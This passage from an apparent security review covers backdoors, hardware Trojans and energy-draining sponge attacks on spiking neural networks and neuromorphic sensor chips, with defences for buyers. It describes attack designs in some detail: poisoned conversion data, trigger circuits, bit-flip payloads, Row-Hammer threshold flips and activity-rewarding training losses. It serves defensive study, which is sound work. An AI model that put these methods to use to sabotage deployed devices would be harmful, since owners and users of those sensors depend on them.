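The experiments on rounding, pruning and malicious compression tools all used conventional networks. For spiking networks, the best evidence concerns ordinary backdoors that survive conversion. In *Data Poisoning-based Backdoor Attack Framework against Supervised Learning Rules*, Jin, Lin and colleagues (2024) poisoned conventional image classifiers and converted them into spiking networks. They measured how much of the backdoor remained using the migration rate, which is the attack success rate after conversion divided by the rate before it.

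With one conversion method on CIFAR-10, the migration rate depended on the share of training data that was poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 2%, attack success fell from 96% to 61% after conversion, a migration rate of 63%. At poisoning rates of 6% or more, the migration rate stayed above 93% and peaked at 99.9%. With another method, which sets thresholds from the largest value each layer produces, the migration rate was above 99% at every poisoning rate tested.

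These tests favoured the attacker because the conversion software also used poisoned data. Such software runs reference examples through the conventional network to measure how large each layer's outputs become, then scales the weights or thresholds to match. With clean reference examples, the average migration rate fell from 92% to 24%.

A likely reason is that a spiking neuron can fire at most once per time step. Suppose a unit in the conventional network outputs at most 4 for clean images but 8 when the trigger is present. If the reference data contain only clean images, the software makes one spike per step represent 4. The unit then can't output more than 4 when the trigger is present, so half of the trigger's signal is lost. If the reference data include the trigger, one spike per step represents 8 and the whole signal gets through.

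The 24% figure needs some caution because the paper gives conflicting results. It reports 24% for converting a poisoned network with clean data and then training the spiking version further on clean data, but elsewhere it reports attack success rates above 85% for the same procedure. A later test of the procedure supports the lower figure, with success rates that stayed around 11% in one network design and fell to about 9% in the best cases in the other. Still, a buyer who converts a model should supply its own clean reference data, which costs almost nothing.

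Conversion can also leave signs of a backdoor. In one comparison, a converted VGG11 network with a backdoor classified 61% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 82% for a clean one. Accuracy and attack success in the converted VGG11 networks also fluctuated a lot during the first 100 time steps before settling, so a device that stops early to save energy could behave differently from the same network in a longer test on a PC.

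### A backdoor in one of many selectable networks

Some devices switch between models while they run. A SuperNet is a single set of weights that contains many smaller networks, called subnetworks, that share most of those weights. The device uses a small, fast subnetwork when power or time is short and a larger, more accurate one otherwise. For example, a car might slow down in a storm and switch to a larger subnetwork to read road signs.

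*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) shows how to hide a backdoor in one chosen subnetwork of a SuperNet, which is difficult because the subnetworks share weights. When the researchers poisoned a traffic-sign SuperNet in the usual way, the trigger worked in nearly every subnetwork. Training only the chosen subnetwork on poisoned data still spread the backdoor widely.

The researchers solved this by training the chosen subnetwork to respond to the trigger and randomly selected others to give correct answers to the same triggered images. Errors counted more in subnetworks that were further from the chosen one. The researchers measured this distance by the amount of computation, the layout of the layers or the number of shared weights. The attack succeeded about 99% of the time in the chosen subnetwork, about as often as ordinary poisoning. In the traffic-sign example,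 its success rate in the other sampled subnetworks stayed close to chance.

A SuperNet can contain up to 10^19 subnetworks, too many to test one by one. But a backdoor aimed at one subnetwork also affects some of its neighbours. Oygenblik and colleagues estimate that a defender would need to sample 66 subnetworks on average to find the backdoor, or up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted attacks. If one subnetwork in 66 shows the backdoor, about 200 random samples would give a 95% chance of including at least one that does. This assumes the defender's test detects the backdoor when run on an affected subnetwork.

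A product maker can avoid most of this search by choosing a few subnetworks, testing each one and preventing the device from selecting any others. This gives up some of the flexibility that makes a SuperNet attractive, but small sensors rarely need billions of settings. The experiments used conventional image classifiers, so they don't show whether the attack would work on a spiking SuperNet.

### Testing the model that will run

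None of these studies compiled its models with a neuromorphic vendor's tools or ran them on a neuromorphic chip. There is reason to expect rounding attacks to carry over, since BrainChip's AKD1500, for example, runs converted conventional models at low precision. But converting a model for a chip makes several changes at once, and a backdoor that depends on weights lying just above a rounding boundary might not survive them all.

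Even before that question is settled, buyers should test the final compiled model on the device that will run it, with the same precision, thresholds and number of time steps as the product. Dardini and colleagues point out that testing the compressed models would have exposed the harmful behaviour in all of their experiments.

That is true partly because their attacks needed no trigger. For backdoors that do need one, the test set should include plausible triggers, such as flashing lights, extra squares of events and recordings played at unusual speeds. Backdoor detectors should also be run on the compressed model. The four detectors that Ma and colleagues tried found nothing in the 32-bit versions, and two also missed the backdoor after compression.

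It also helps to compare the model's answers before and after conversion, one recording at a time. The digit recogniser on Speck, for example, made many more errors after conversion. Wrong answers spread over all ten digits would suggest ordinary conversion loss, but if most of them were "0", the buyer should investigate the cause.

A passing result applies only to the exact model file and settings tested. A new compiler version, lower precision or a shorter run requires another test. A digital signature can then confirm that each device carries the version that passed.

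## Malicious circuits in the chip

A chip may run a model incorrectly even if the model file on the device is identical to the one that passed every test. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits made during design or manufacture. Its trigger circuit detects a rare condition, such as a particular input, an unusual signal inside the network or a certain number of uses. Its payload then alters the computation, for example by changing a weight, forcing a neuron to fire or raising the score of one answer. Until the condition occurs, the chip works normally.

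### Where a Trojan can enter

Chip designers buy ready-made circuit blocks from other firms, exchange design files with them, and usually pay a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other firms) to make the chip. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evil from Within* that the designer, a block's seller, the foundry or someone who intercepts the files could add a Trojan, often without help from the others.

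An attacker can also add a Trojan through the software that generates the circuits. FINN, an open-source compiler, turns a quantized network into circuits for an FPGA, a chip that customers can rewire after manufacture. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) describes an altered version of the compiler that added a Trojan to the network's last layer without changing the user's model or weights. The trigger circuit counted inputs. In the most damaging version, the chip gave the same answer to every image from the fifth onwards, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.19% to 10.00%. FINN can compare the generated circuit with the original model, but this check uses a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the count never reached five.

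A user who ran a few dozen images in a row would have noticed this version. Ahmed and colleagues used a count of five for the demonstration and note that an attacker could choose a larger number. A Trojan that waited for the millionth input would stay dormant through dozens of runs of the 10,000 N-MNIST test recordings. As with a malicious compression tool, a better check would be to compare the result with that of a clean copy, especially since the Trojan increased the use of the FPGA's basic logic cells by up to 6.7%.

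### Trojans that disable a spiking network

*NeuroAttack* (Venceslai, Marchisio and colleagues, 2020) describes the earliest Trojan designed for spiking networks. Its trigger is image noise that makes one chosen neuron unusually active. A circuit counts that neuron's spikes, and if the total passes a limit, the payload flips individual bits in the stored weights. One flipped bit can change a weight a lot. In a common 8-bit format, for example, flipping the first bit of 5 (00000101) turns it into −123.

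Networks tolerate many random bit flips, but a few well-chosen ones can do severe damage. About 30 ruined two digit-recognition networks, and four reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 79% to about 10%. Attackers can also choose flips that raise a network's energy use. In the best case for the attacker, noise in the images activated a hardware Trojan on all 10,000 test images, and the Trojan never activated without the noise. When the Trojan used a neuron deeper in the network, it activated on 7,585 noisy images and five ordinary ones.

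This attacker has to know the network's weights when designing the chip, which is unlikely if customers load their own networks later. Venceslai and colleagues developed the attack on conventional networks and relied on conversion to transfer it to spiking ones. They did not build the circuit, but estimated that the parts that flip the bits would need 72 transistors to flip four bits or 540 to flip 30. The circuit would also need a comparator and a spike counter.

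The Trojan that Raptis and colleagues designed fits around a single neuron, and the vendor can build it before the client's network exists. Its trigger circuit detects a pattern of spikes instead of a total. In the main simulation, the pattern lasted ten steps of one millisecond, with a spike at every other step. None of the 1,341 gesture recordings produced this pattern at the chosen neuron. The researchers found an input that did by working backwards through the trained network, much as training does, but adjusting the input instead of the weights. This input lasted 15 milliseconds and took about two minutes to compute.

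Once the pattern appears, the neuron fires at every step, even if nothing is happening in front of the sensor, and the extra spikes spread through the later layers. The researchers simulated this fault in each neuron in turn to find the one that would do the most damage. The table shows the worst case among the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the worst neuron firing nonstop | Accuracy expected by chance |
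|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST (10 digits) | 98.19% | 8.90% | 10% |
| DVS128 Gesture (11 gestures) | 86.36% | 9.09% | 9.1% |
| Spiking Heidelberg Digits (spoken digits, 20 classes) | 76.59% | 5.17% | 5% |

The accuracy of all three networks fell close to chance, as it would if they gave the same answer every time. Raptis and colleagues simulated the whole attack, from the crafted input to the wrong answers, only on DVS128 Gesture. They used a neuron in the first layer, which would reduce accuracy to about 17%. In one example, the network classified a clockwise movement of the left arm as a wave of the right hand.

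They also built the Trojan into a spiking accelerator on an FPGA and tested it on a fourth task, recognising the symbols on playing cards. Accuracy fell from 85% to 25% because the network always answered "hearts". The Trojan added 62 logic cells to 44,704 (0.138%) and raised power use from 3.516 to 3.517 watts (0.028%).

These percentages would differ on a small sensor chip. The FPGA draws almost 6,000 times as much power as Speck did while recognising digits. An extra milliwatt would more than double Speck's consumption, but the same Trojan would need much less power in custom silicon than on an FPGA.

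This attack is closer to sabotage than to a backdoor that selects an answer. Once the attack was activated, a gesture sensor would get most gestures wrong, even after the trigger was gone, and the attacker would not choose the wrong answers. The owner would probably notice and replace the sensor. The attack could still suit someone who wanted a drone to fail at a particular moment.

The trigger would also be difficult to deliver through a camera, because it consists of events at particular pixels that change every millisecond. Raptis and colleagues tested it only as digital input. They describe the damage as permanent, but the type of circuit that records the activation normally loses its state without power. Switching the device off and on might therefore restore it until someone presents the trigger again.

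### Trojans that select an answer

An attacker who wants a chip to give a chosen answer usually needs to know the model it will run, which may not exist when the chip is designed. Warnecke and colleagues dealt with this by making the Trojan programmable. The chip leaves the factory with an inactive circuit that can swap weights. The attacker later extracts the model from a device in use, works out a few weight changes that create a backdoor, and loads them into the Trojan, perhaps in a car workshop or through an update. From then on, the chip replaces those weights as they arrive from memory. The model file stays the same, so it still passes any check on its contents.

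A test of this attack used a commercial AI accelerator from Xilinx running a traffic-sign classifier. With 30 weights swapped, the chip classified stop signs as right-of-way signs 78.15% of the time when the image contained a trigger covering 6.25% of its area. Swapping more weights raised the success rate to only about 83%. Accuracy on signs without the trigger stayed at about 94%, the same as for the quantized model without the backdoor. The Trojan added 0.24% to the accelerator's circuitry and did not slow it down.

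The attacker needs access twice, once before or during manufacture and once to the device in use. Warnecke and colleagues think that governments and multinational companies could manage this. Another Trojan might help the attacker extract the model. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a simulated Trojan for analogue neural chips that leaked more than 90% of the weights through changes in power use.

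HAMLOCK, the attack split between the model and the chip, needs far less from the hardware. Amgain and colleagues changed the weights of one to three neurons so that they responded very strongly to a trigger, a 3 × 3 pixel square. This response is too isolated to change the model's answer, so it still classifies triggered images correctly on its own. On the malicious chip, one circuit reads a few bits to check whether those neurons' values are unusually high. If they are, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

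The one-neuron version succeeded on every triggered image in four datasets, and the three-neuron version succeeded on 93% to 100%. Without the malicious chip, the success rate was at most 0.6%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points. Tuning the three-neuron version took 100 ordinary images, though five were enough for a success rate of 70%.

The model passed every scan that Amgain and colleagues tried:

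- Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that switches many images to one class, and MNTD looks for signs of tampering in a model as a whole. Neither flagged any of the models.
- IBD-PSC and TED use the model's inner workings to spot triggered images. They did about as well as guessing, although they caught 81% to 100% of the triggered images for a conventional backdoor.
- STRIP and another method, BBCaL, need only inputs and answers. They failed even with the malicious chip running, but they also mostly missed the conventional backdoor, so this result says less about HAMLOCK.

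Retraining the model or removing some of its neurons didn't help much either. The one-neuron version still succeeded every time, and the three-neuron version at least 89% of the time.

The Trojan added at most 0.10% to the area of each of the three accelerator designs that Amgain and colleagues examined with chip-design software. The three-neuron version needs about 0.024 milliwatts of extra power. That is 0.01% of what an accelerator drawing 187 milliwatts uses, but 3.39% of what the smallest accelerator uses, which draws 0.70 milliwatts, about as much as Speck. A Trojan may therefore be harder to hide in a very low-power chip.

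HAMLOCK's circuit reads the 32-bit numbers that conventional networks produce, so a spiking version would have to count spikes, as NeuroAttack does, or detect a pattern, as the Trojan of Raptis and colleagues does. Both approaches seem feasible, but Amgain and colleagues didn't test them.

They also argue, without having tested it, that hardware inspection would fail. In their view, ordinary tests would almost never produce the rare activity that triggers the Trojan, and normal differences between chips would hide its power use. The second argument is less convincing for a 3.39% increase in power use than for one of 0.01%. One of the researchers, Swarup Bhunia, was more optimistic in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, saying that an effective defence could combine checks on the finished chip with monitoring of the model in use.

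### Documented cases and disputes

Amgain and colleagues cite two real products as evidence that hardware backdoors exist, but it is unclear whether anyone maliciously planted a backdoor in either product. In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in a military-grade FPGA, Actel's ProASIC3. They had extracted a secret key that gave access to protected functions. Microsemi, which had bought Actel, replied that the key belonged to an internal test facility that it disabled in all the chips it shipped.

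In the second case, from 2019, researchers found that an attacker who already controlled a Cisco network device could rewrite the configuration of an FPGA and so defeat secure boot, which checks that only approved software starts. This design flaw is listed as a vulnerability in the notice that Amgain and colleagues cite.

In the best-known allegation, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had added tiny spying chips to server boards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and Bloomberg did not produce one of the chips for outside examination.

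None of these cases involved a neural network, but they show how hard it can be to establish intent, because a test function and a backdoor may use the same circuit. An undocumented way into a chip is a risk whatever its purpose, so buyers should ask vendors to list every test and debugging function and explain how they disable each one.

### What each countermeasure needs and misses

| Countermeasure | What it needs | What it can miss |
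|---|---|---|
| Design verification | The design files and a checker independent of the designer | Changes made at the foundry |
| Test patterns | A working chip and a good idea of possible triggers | Rare or delayed triggers |
| Side-channel comparison | Precise measurements and usually a chip known to be clean | Trojans that differ less from a clean chip than clean chips do from each other |
| Imaging | An electron microscope, specialists and a chip to destroy | Disguised circuits; Trojans in other production runs |
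| Split manufacturing | Two compatible foundries, at least one of them trusted | Trojans already in the design |
| Trusted foundry | A factory with vetted staff and controlled access | Trojans already in the design |
| Randomised mapping of neurons | A compiler that the buyer can trust | Trojans that work wherever the neurons are placed |

Design verification compares a circuit with its specification, but chip buyers rarely receive the design files. The designer's own verification offers buyers no protection if the designer is the attacker. Warnecke and colleagues suggest publishing designs so that outsiders can check them, though a foundry could still produce a chip that differs from the published design. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys ways to use language models for such verification, with AI accelerators as the main example. These models could reduce the work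 of reading a large design, but only for people with access to the design files.

Ordinary test data are very unlikely to reveal a Trojan, according to *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). Factory tests are designed to find accidental faults rather than Trojans. Spyrou and colleagues describe test inputs, some no longer than a few ordinary recordings, that activate every neuron and make such faults show up in the output. A chip with a dormant Trojan can pass this kind of test because the circuit around the Trojan still works.

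Raptis and colleagues propose searching for the trigger. The tester would compute inputs that produce suspicious spike patterns at each neuron, feed them to the chip and check whether it still worked afterwards. For an N-MNIST network with 1,790 neurons and patterns of up to ten steps, they consider a complete search impossible because they estimate it would take about 18.3 million inputs.

That estimate looks too high. There are only 2,046 patterns of one to ten steps, which gives about 3.7 million combinations of pattern and neuron. Computing the inputs at two minutes each would take one graphics processor about 14 years, but 100 processors about seven weeks. Testing only the neurons that could do serious damage would take less time. However, an attacker could easily counter this by using a longer pattern, since each extra step roughly doubles the search.

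Side-channel testing compares a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions with those of a clean chip. Other chips from the same vendor can't serve as the clean reference if they all contain the Trojan. Trojans may be easier to detect in spiking chips, because the neurons are mostly silent while the trigger circuit designed by Raptis and colleagues runs all the time. The researchers suggest that electromagnetic, thermal or laser measurements could detect this constant activity even without a clean chip for comparison, but they have not tested this.

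To image a chip, a laboratory opens it, removes it layer by layer and photographs each layer with an electron microscope, and software reconstructs the circuit. A neuromorphic chip often consists of many identical cores, so an addition to one of them could stand out. An attacker could avoid this by putting the same circuit in every core and activating only one. The inspector also has to recognise a malicious function in an unfamiliar design, unless the designer supplies files for comparison. A foundry normally uses the same templates for a whole production run, so one clean sample is good evidence about that run but not about the next. Warnecke and colleagues consider such inspections infeasible in practice, and say that even governments could not examine large numbers of chips this way.

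Split manufacturing is meant to keep the foundry from knowing where to put a Trojan. One factory makes the transistors, and a second, trusted one adds the upper layers of wiring, so the first never sees the complete circuit. The repeated cores of a neuromorphic chip might make the missing wiring easier to guess. Having a trusted foundry make the whole chip avoids that problem, and Warnecke and colleagues consider it necessary for security-critical uses. But neither option would stop the attack described by Raptis and colleagues, in which the vendor's Trojan is already in the design when it reaches the factory. A company that buys a few thousand finished sensors also has little influence over who makes them.

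Randomised mapping could be much cheaper. Warnecke and colleagues suggest shuffling the weights before they reach the accelerator, so that their Trojan can't locate the ones it is meant to replace. The same idea could work against the spiking Trojan, which depends on the compiler placing one particular neuron at the altered spot. If a buyer placed 1,790 neurons at random in 1,790 positions, that neuron would land there once in 1,790 attempts on average. Any other neuron placed there would be unlikely to produce the right pattern in response to the crafted input.

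Shuffling leaves the Trojan in the chip, and it fails if the vendor's compiler secretly controls the placement. It is also impossible on a chip built for one fixed network. A more thorough method, oblivious RAM, hides which memory addresses a chip is using. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls this method unrealistic for neural-network accelerators because they use memory heavily.

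Monitoring the chip during use could limit the damage from a Trojan that these checks miss. Spyrou and colleagues describe a small counter that tracks a neuron's output and resets whenever an input spike arrives. If the neuron keeps firing without input, the counter overflows and the chip can switch that neuron off. Switching it off reduces accuracy only slightly if the network was trained with some neurons randomly disabled. However, the monitor was meant for accidental faults, and a dishonest vendor could feed it false spikes.

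The device can also replay a few stored recordings while idle and compare its answers with the correct ones. This check would quickly expose a network that had started giving the same answer to every input, but not a Trojan like HAMLOCK, which causes errors only while the trigger is present.

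## Attacks that drain energy while the answers stay correct

A sponge attack raises a model's energy use or delay while keeping its answers correct or nearly correct. If the answers don't change, checking them can't reveal the attack. A sensor that should run for years on one battery could fail early, and its owner might blame the battery. Most sponge attacks are not backdoors, because they need no trigger, but they can enter by the same routes, such as an outside trainer or tampering with stored settings.

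### Why energy use depends on the input

A spiking chip's energy use roughly follows its synaptic operations, so an input that causes more spikes costs more to process. Each spike causes one operation for every outgoing connection of the neuron that fired:

synaptic operations = sum over neurons of (spikes × outgoing connections)

energy = synaptic operations × energy per operation

A neuron with 100 outgoing connections causes 400 operations when it fires four times, whereas a neuron with 10 would have to fire 40 times to cause as many.

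In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), Raptis and Stratigopoulos, two of the researchers behind the spiking Trojan, applied these formulas to Intel's Loihi 1 chip, which uses 23.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. They estimated that classifying a DVS128 Gesture recording takes 8.98 millijoules on average, which corresponds to about 380 million operations.

The researchers estimated these figures by counting operations in software and multiplying the counts by the published energy per operation. They left out the power a chip draws when idle and the energy used to update membrane potentials, so a real chip would use more energy in total and the same attack would raise its consumption by a smaller percentage.

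The number of spikes an attack can add is also limited, because a neuron can fire at most once per time step. The less a network normally fires, and so the more efficient it is, the more energy an attack can waste. The neuron in the first worked example fires every fourth step, so no input could make it fire more than four times as often. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025), one image classifier produced about 12.5% of the spikes it could have, which leaves room for an eightfold increase.

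### Inputs that make a network work harder

Raptis and Stratigopoulos tested two kinds of sponge input on three spiking networks, assuming an attacker who knows the network's weights. For the first kind, they used an optimisation procedure to add and remove events separately for each recording, aiming to make every neuron fire as often as possible. The procedure also aimed to keep the output neuron for the original answer active and limit the number of changes. For the second kind, they computed one fixed pattern of changes from 100 to 200 training recordings and applied it to every test recording.

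| Dataset | Changes | Positions changed | Spikes | Synaptic operations | Answers unchanged | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | tailored | 5,494 | × 1.87 | × 1.50 | 99.5% | 98.2%, 97.7% |
| N-MNIST | fixed | 2,936 | × 1.39 | × 1.19 | 91% | 98.2%, 90.2% |
| Spiking Heidelberg Digits | tailored | 2,167 | × 1.80 | × 1.61 | 99.9% | 76.2%, 76.1% |
| Spiking Heidelberg Digits | fixed | 304 | × 1.33 | × 1.24 | 73% | 76.2%, 65.8% |
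| DVS128 Gesture | tailored | 54,569 | × 2.46 | × 2.60 | 98.5% | 86.7%, 85.2% |
| DVS128 Gesture | fixed | 30,465 | × 1.05 | × 1.09 | 89% | 86.7%, 81.1% |

The tailored changes worked as a sponge attack, but they are impractical in a working sensor. Finding the best change for one gesture took about four minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, while the gesture lasts 1.45 seconds.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos therefore consider the fixed pattern the realistic threat. It takes about a minute to compute and almost no effort to apply. But it changed more than a quarter of the answers on the spoken digits, and a user might notice that long before the battery ran down.

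They suggest that an attacker could deliver the pattern through stuck pixels, a fixed light or an altered sensor driver. The driver seems the most plausible, because the pattern specifies particular pixels at particular milliseconds and also removes events, which a light can't do selectively. They tested the pattern only in software.

The changes are also easier to detect than they look as a share of the input. On N-MNIST, the tailored changes affect only 0.8% of all positions in a recording, but that is more positions than an average recording has events (about 4,170). A device that counted incoming events would probably detect the attack.

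An earlier attack, SpikeAttack (2022), worked on ordinary photographs that software had turned into spikes. *Energy-Latency Attacks*, a 2025 survey by Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, explains that the attack searched for small changes to a photograph that would make neurons receive more spikes. According to Raptis and Stratigopoulos, it increased the number of spikes by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 and left more than 95% of answers unchanged.

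### What the extra work does to a battery

Suppose the gesture sensor classifies one recording per second and has a 10 watt-hour battery, which holds 36,000 joules. At 8.98 millijoules per recording, the network draws 8.98 milliwatts on average. The last column also includes an assumed total of 10 milliwatts for the camera, the radio and the chip's idle power.

| Input | Network's power | Battery life, network alone | Battery life, whole device |
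|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings | 8.98 mW | 46 days | 22 days |
| Fixed pattern | 9.79 mW | 43 days | 21 days |
| Tailored changes | 22.22 mW | 19 days | 13 days |

(The tailored figure is about 2.5 times the ordinary one instead of 2.6, because the ratio in the earlier table is an average over individual recordings.)

The fixed pattern wastes about 70 joules a day but shortens the whole device's battery life by only one day in 22. The percentage increase in the device's energy use equals the network's share of that use multiplied by the percentage increase in the network's own use, which here is 47% × 9%, or about 4%. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that, for AI systems generally, a large increase in a model's work may do little harm to the system around it, depending on how much of the total the model accounts for and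 how much slack there is.

The calculation assumes that someone is always gesturing. A real sensor might face an empty room 99% of the time, when its network would use almost no energy. The network would then normally use about 8 joules a day. If the fixed pattern added as much work to an empty scene as to a gesture, which nobody has tested, the network would use about 78 joules a day, almost ten times as much. A lamp that flickered all day might increase energy use similarly without any optimisation. Attacks could therefore multiply the energy use of sensors that rely on long quiet periods by more than the published ratios suggest.

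### Waste that a trainer builds into the model

An outside trainer can make every input expensive, so nobody has to tamper with the sensor later. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, did this to conventional networks on a simulated chip that saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero. They rewarded the network for activity during training:

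total loss = sum over all examples of loss(f(x), y) − λ × sum over selected examples of activity(x)

activity(x) = sum over units of a² / (a² + σ)

The symbols f, x and y mean the same as in the earlier formulas, and λ sets the strength of the attack. Each a is one unit's output, and σ is a small constant. The second formula is a smooth approximation of the number of units with nonzero outputs, so gradient descent can use it. If σ is 0.001, a unit with an output of 0 counts as 0, one with 0.1 counts as 0.91 and one with 1 counts as 0.999. Training can therefore switch on many units weakly, which uses more energy but barely affects the answer. The attack does not alter the training examples or their labels.

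The attack had the largest effect on a network that classified photographs of faces. Skipping zeros normally cut the network's energy use to 63% of what the chip would otherwise need. After the attack, it used 98%, which is 57% more energy than before, and its accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.7%. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 network used 23% more energy and its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.9%.

The attack had less effect when Brachemi Meftah and colleagues repeated it on the same network design and dataset for their survey. Estimated energy rose only 0.6%, from 50.57 to 50.88 millijoules. Their clean network already used 87% of the maximum, so its energy use could not have risen by more than about 15%. They may also have chosen milder settings.

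The evidence from real devices is mixed too. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, ran clean and poisoned image classifiers on two phone processors. On the newer one, the same job used 16% of the battery with a clean model and up to 21% with a poisoned one. But the phone's logs of current and voltage show that the poisoned model used only about 2% more energy in total. It drew about 12% more power during most of the run and finished about 9% sooner. On the older processor, the researchers could not establish a clear effect.

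None of these experiments used spiking networks. The method should also work on them, because a trainer could reward spikes instead of non-zero outputs, and spiking chips depend even more on inactivity to save energy. It is unknown how much energy the method would waste or how much it would reduce accuracy.

A buyer can try to repair a poisoned model by retraining it with the attacker's reward for high energy use turned into a penalty. This cut the face classifier's energy use from 98% to 56% of the maximum and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point. It worked badly on one traffic-sign network, where energy use fell only from 96% to 91% and accuracy dropped by almost three points. Cinà and colleagues found that a full repair takes about as much computation as training a new model.

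Pruning, which removes some of a network's neurons, takes fewer resources. In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) poisoned conventional networks that recognise movements from wearable sensors, then pruned them. Removing 10% of the neurons reduced energy use and delay with little loss of accuracy, but removing more made the networks less accurate. The researchers measured energy on a desktop PC, with a tool that sometimes reported zero because the amounts were too small, so the results are weak evidence about wearable devices.

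### Flipping bits in the firing threshold

An attacker can also waste energy by changing a model's settings after delivery. Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe a 2024 attack called EOS that flips a few bits in a spiking network's stored firing thresholds. It uses Row-Hammer, a technique that repeatedly reads certain rows of memory until bits in neighbouring rows change. Lowering a neuron's threshold makes it spike more, which can make neurons in later layers fire more as well.

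Flipping a single bit can change a neuron's behaviour. Suppose a chip stores the threshold 1.0 as 80, or 01010000 in binary. Flipping the fourth bit from the left gives 01000000, which is 64, or a threshold of 0.8. In the first worked example, that change made the neuron fire four times in twelve steps instead of three, so it would cause a third more synaptic operations.

Row-Hammer works on DRAM, the main memory of computers and phones. A small sensor that keeps its thresholds in on-chip memory would generally not be exposed to it, but an attacker who could rewrite the stored settings would get the same result more easily.

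The attacker must choose the bits carefully, because large changes ruin the answers. *Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks* reports that corrupting thresholds with power glitches cut accuracy by up to 85.65%, which a user would notice.

### Energy backdoors with a trigger

In all the attacks above, either the input itself causes the waste or every input is affected. A true energy backdoor would keep consumption normal until a trigger appeared. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues built one for conventional networks (*Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, 2025). They trained the network to put triggered images in a separate class and to process them with more active units. They then removed the extra class and trained the network to label triggered images correctly while keeping the difference in activity.

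The increase in energy use was small. On CIFAR-10, a backdoored ResNet-18 used 86.3% of the maximum energy on ordinary images and 87.3% on triggered ones, compared with 86.6% for a clean network. On a harder dataset, one backdoored network classified only 61% of triggered images correctly, compared with 73% of ordinary images for the clean network.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | When energy is wasted | Tested on |
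|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge input | Knowledge of the network and control of its input | While the altered input arrives | Spiking networks |
| Sponge poisoning | Control of training | On every input | Conventional networks |
| Threshold bit flips | Access to the device's memory | On every input after the change | Spiking networks |
| Energy backdoor | Control of training, and a way to present the trigger | Only when the trigger is present | Conventional networks |

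An energy backdoor would be the hardest to find in a test before purchase, because energy use is normal on ordinary inputs. It is also the least useful for draining a battery, since the attacker would have to keep presenting the trigger.

### Budgets, limits and alarms

The most direct defence is a spike budget, which stops the network when it has done a set amount of work. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters a demanding stage from limits on the results that leave it. In a spiking network, capping the output neurons' spikes would save little energy, because the inner layers would already have done most of the work. The chip therefore has to limit incoming events or count operations as they happen.

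The right budget is hard to choose. In the gesture example, ordinary recordings need 380 million operations on average, the fixed pattern raises this to about 415 million, and tailored changes raise it to about 940 million. A budget of 600 million would stop most tailored inputs, but the fixed pattern would usually stay below it, and an unusually lively gesture might exceed it. When a recording exceeds the budget, the device must either answer early, with a greater risk of error, or give no answer. An attacker who could no longer drain the battery could then use the same inputs to cause errors or missing answers.

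Activity limits can instead be part of the network's design. *Training Energy-Efficient Deep Spiking Neural Networks with Single-Spike Hybrid Input Encoding* (2021) describes networks in which each neuron can fire at most once per image. Six versions of one design, some with this limit and some without, reached between 90% and 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the limit lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points. CIFAR-10 contains only still images, and recognizing a gesture that lasts more than a second may need neurons that can fire repeatedly. The chip itself also has to enforce the limit, because a dishonest trainer could leave it out of the model.

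Protecting the thresholds with extra circuits has a more obvious drawback, which is higher power use. The defences in *Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks* increased it by about 25%, compared with the fixed pattern's 9% on the gesture network.

A power alarm warns the owner when consumption is unusual, without changing the network. It would easily catch the 70% increase that tailored inputs would cause in the sensor from the battery example. It would probably miss the 4% increase from the fixed pattern, because a cold week can affect a battery more than that.

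Counting synaptic operations on a stored recording is much more precise. A digital chip that doesn't learn or use random numbers should produce the same count each time, so a different count would mean that a weight, threshold or other setting had changed. The count should cover operations as well as spikes. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, networks with fewer connections fired more spikes but used up to 8.6 times less energy.

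This test would detect threshold bit flips but not sponge poisoning, because a sponge-poisoned model wastes energy from the first day, leaving the buyer no normal value for comparison. Cinà and colleagues found that clean networks used between 63% and 77% of the maximum energy, depending on the design and dataset. They also showed that an attacker can keep a poisoned model below an energy limit set by the buyer. A version of the same model from a second firm would give a better reference.

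### When spike counts could reveal a backdoor

The same counters might catch some backdoors that change answers, because the count would rise when the device started giving wrong answers. A flashing light that fills the picture produces a burst of events, and the spiking Trojan in the previous section makes a neuron fire nonstop. Miah and colleagues report that BadSNN's triggers increase the number of spikes.

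Other backdoors would barely change the total counts. Swapping frames, as in *T-Backdoor*, keeps the total number of events the same. A backdoor can also redirect activity without increasing it. For example, if the "go" neuron fires eight times and the "stop" neuron twice, instead of the reverse, the total is still ten. Counts for each layer or output neuron would provide more information, but eight spikes from the "go" neuron look the same whether the gesture or a trigger caused them.

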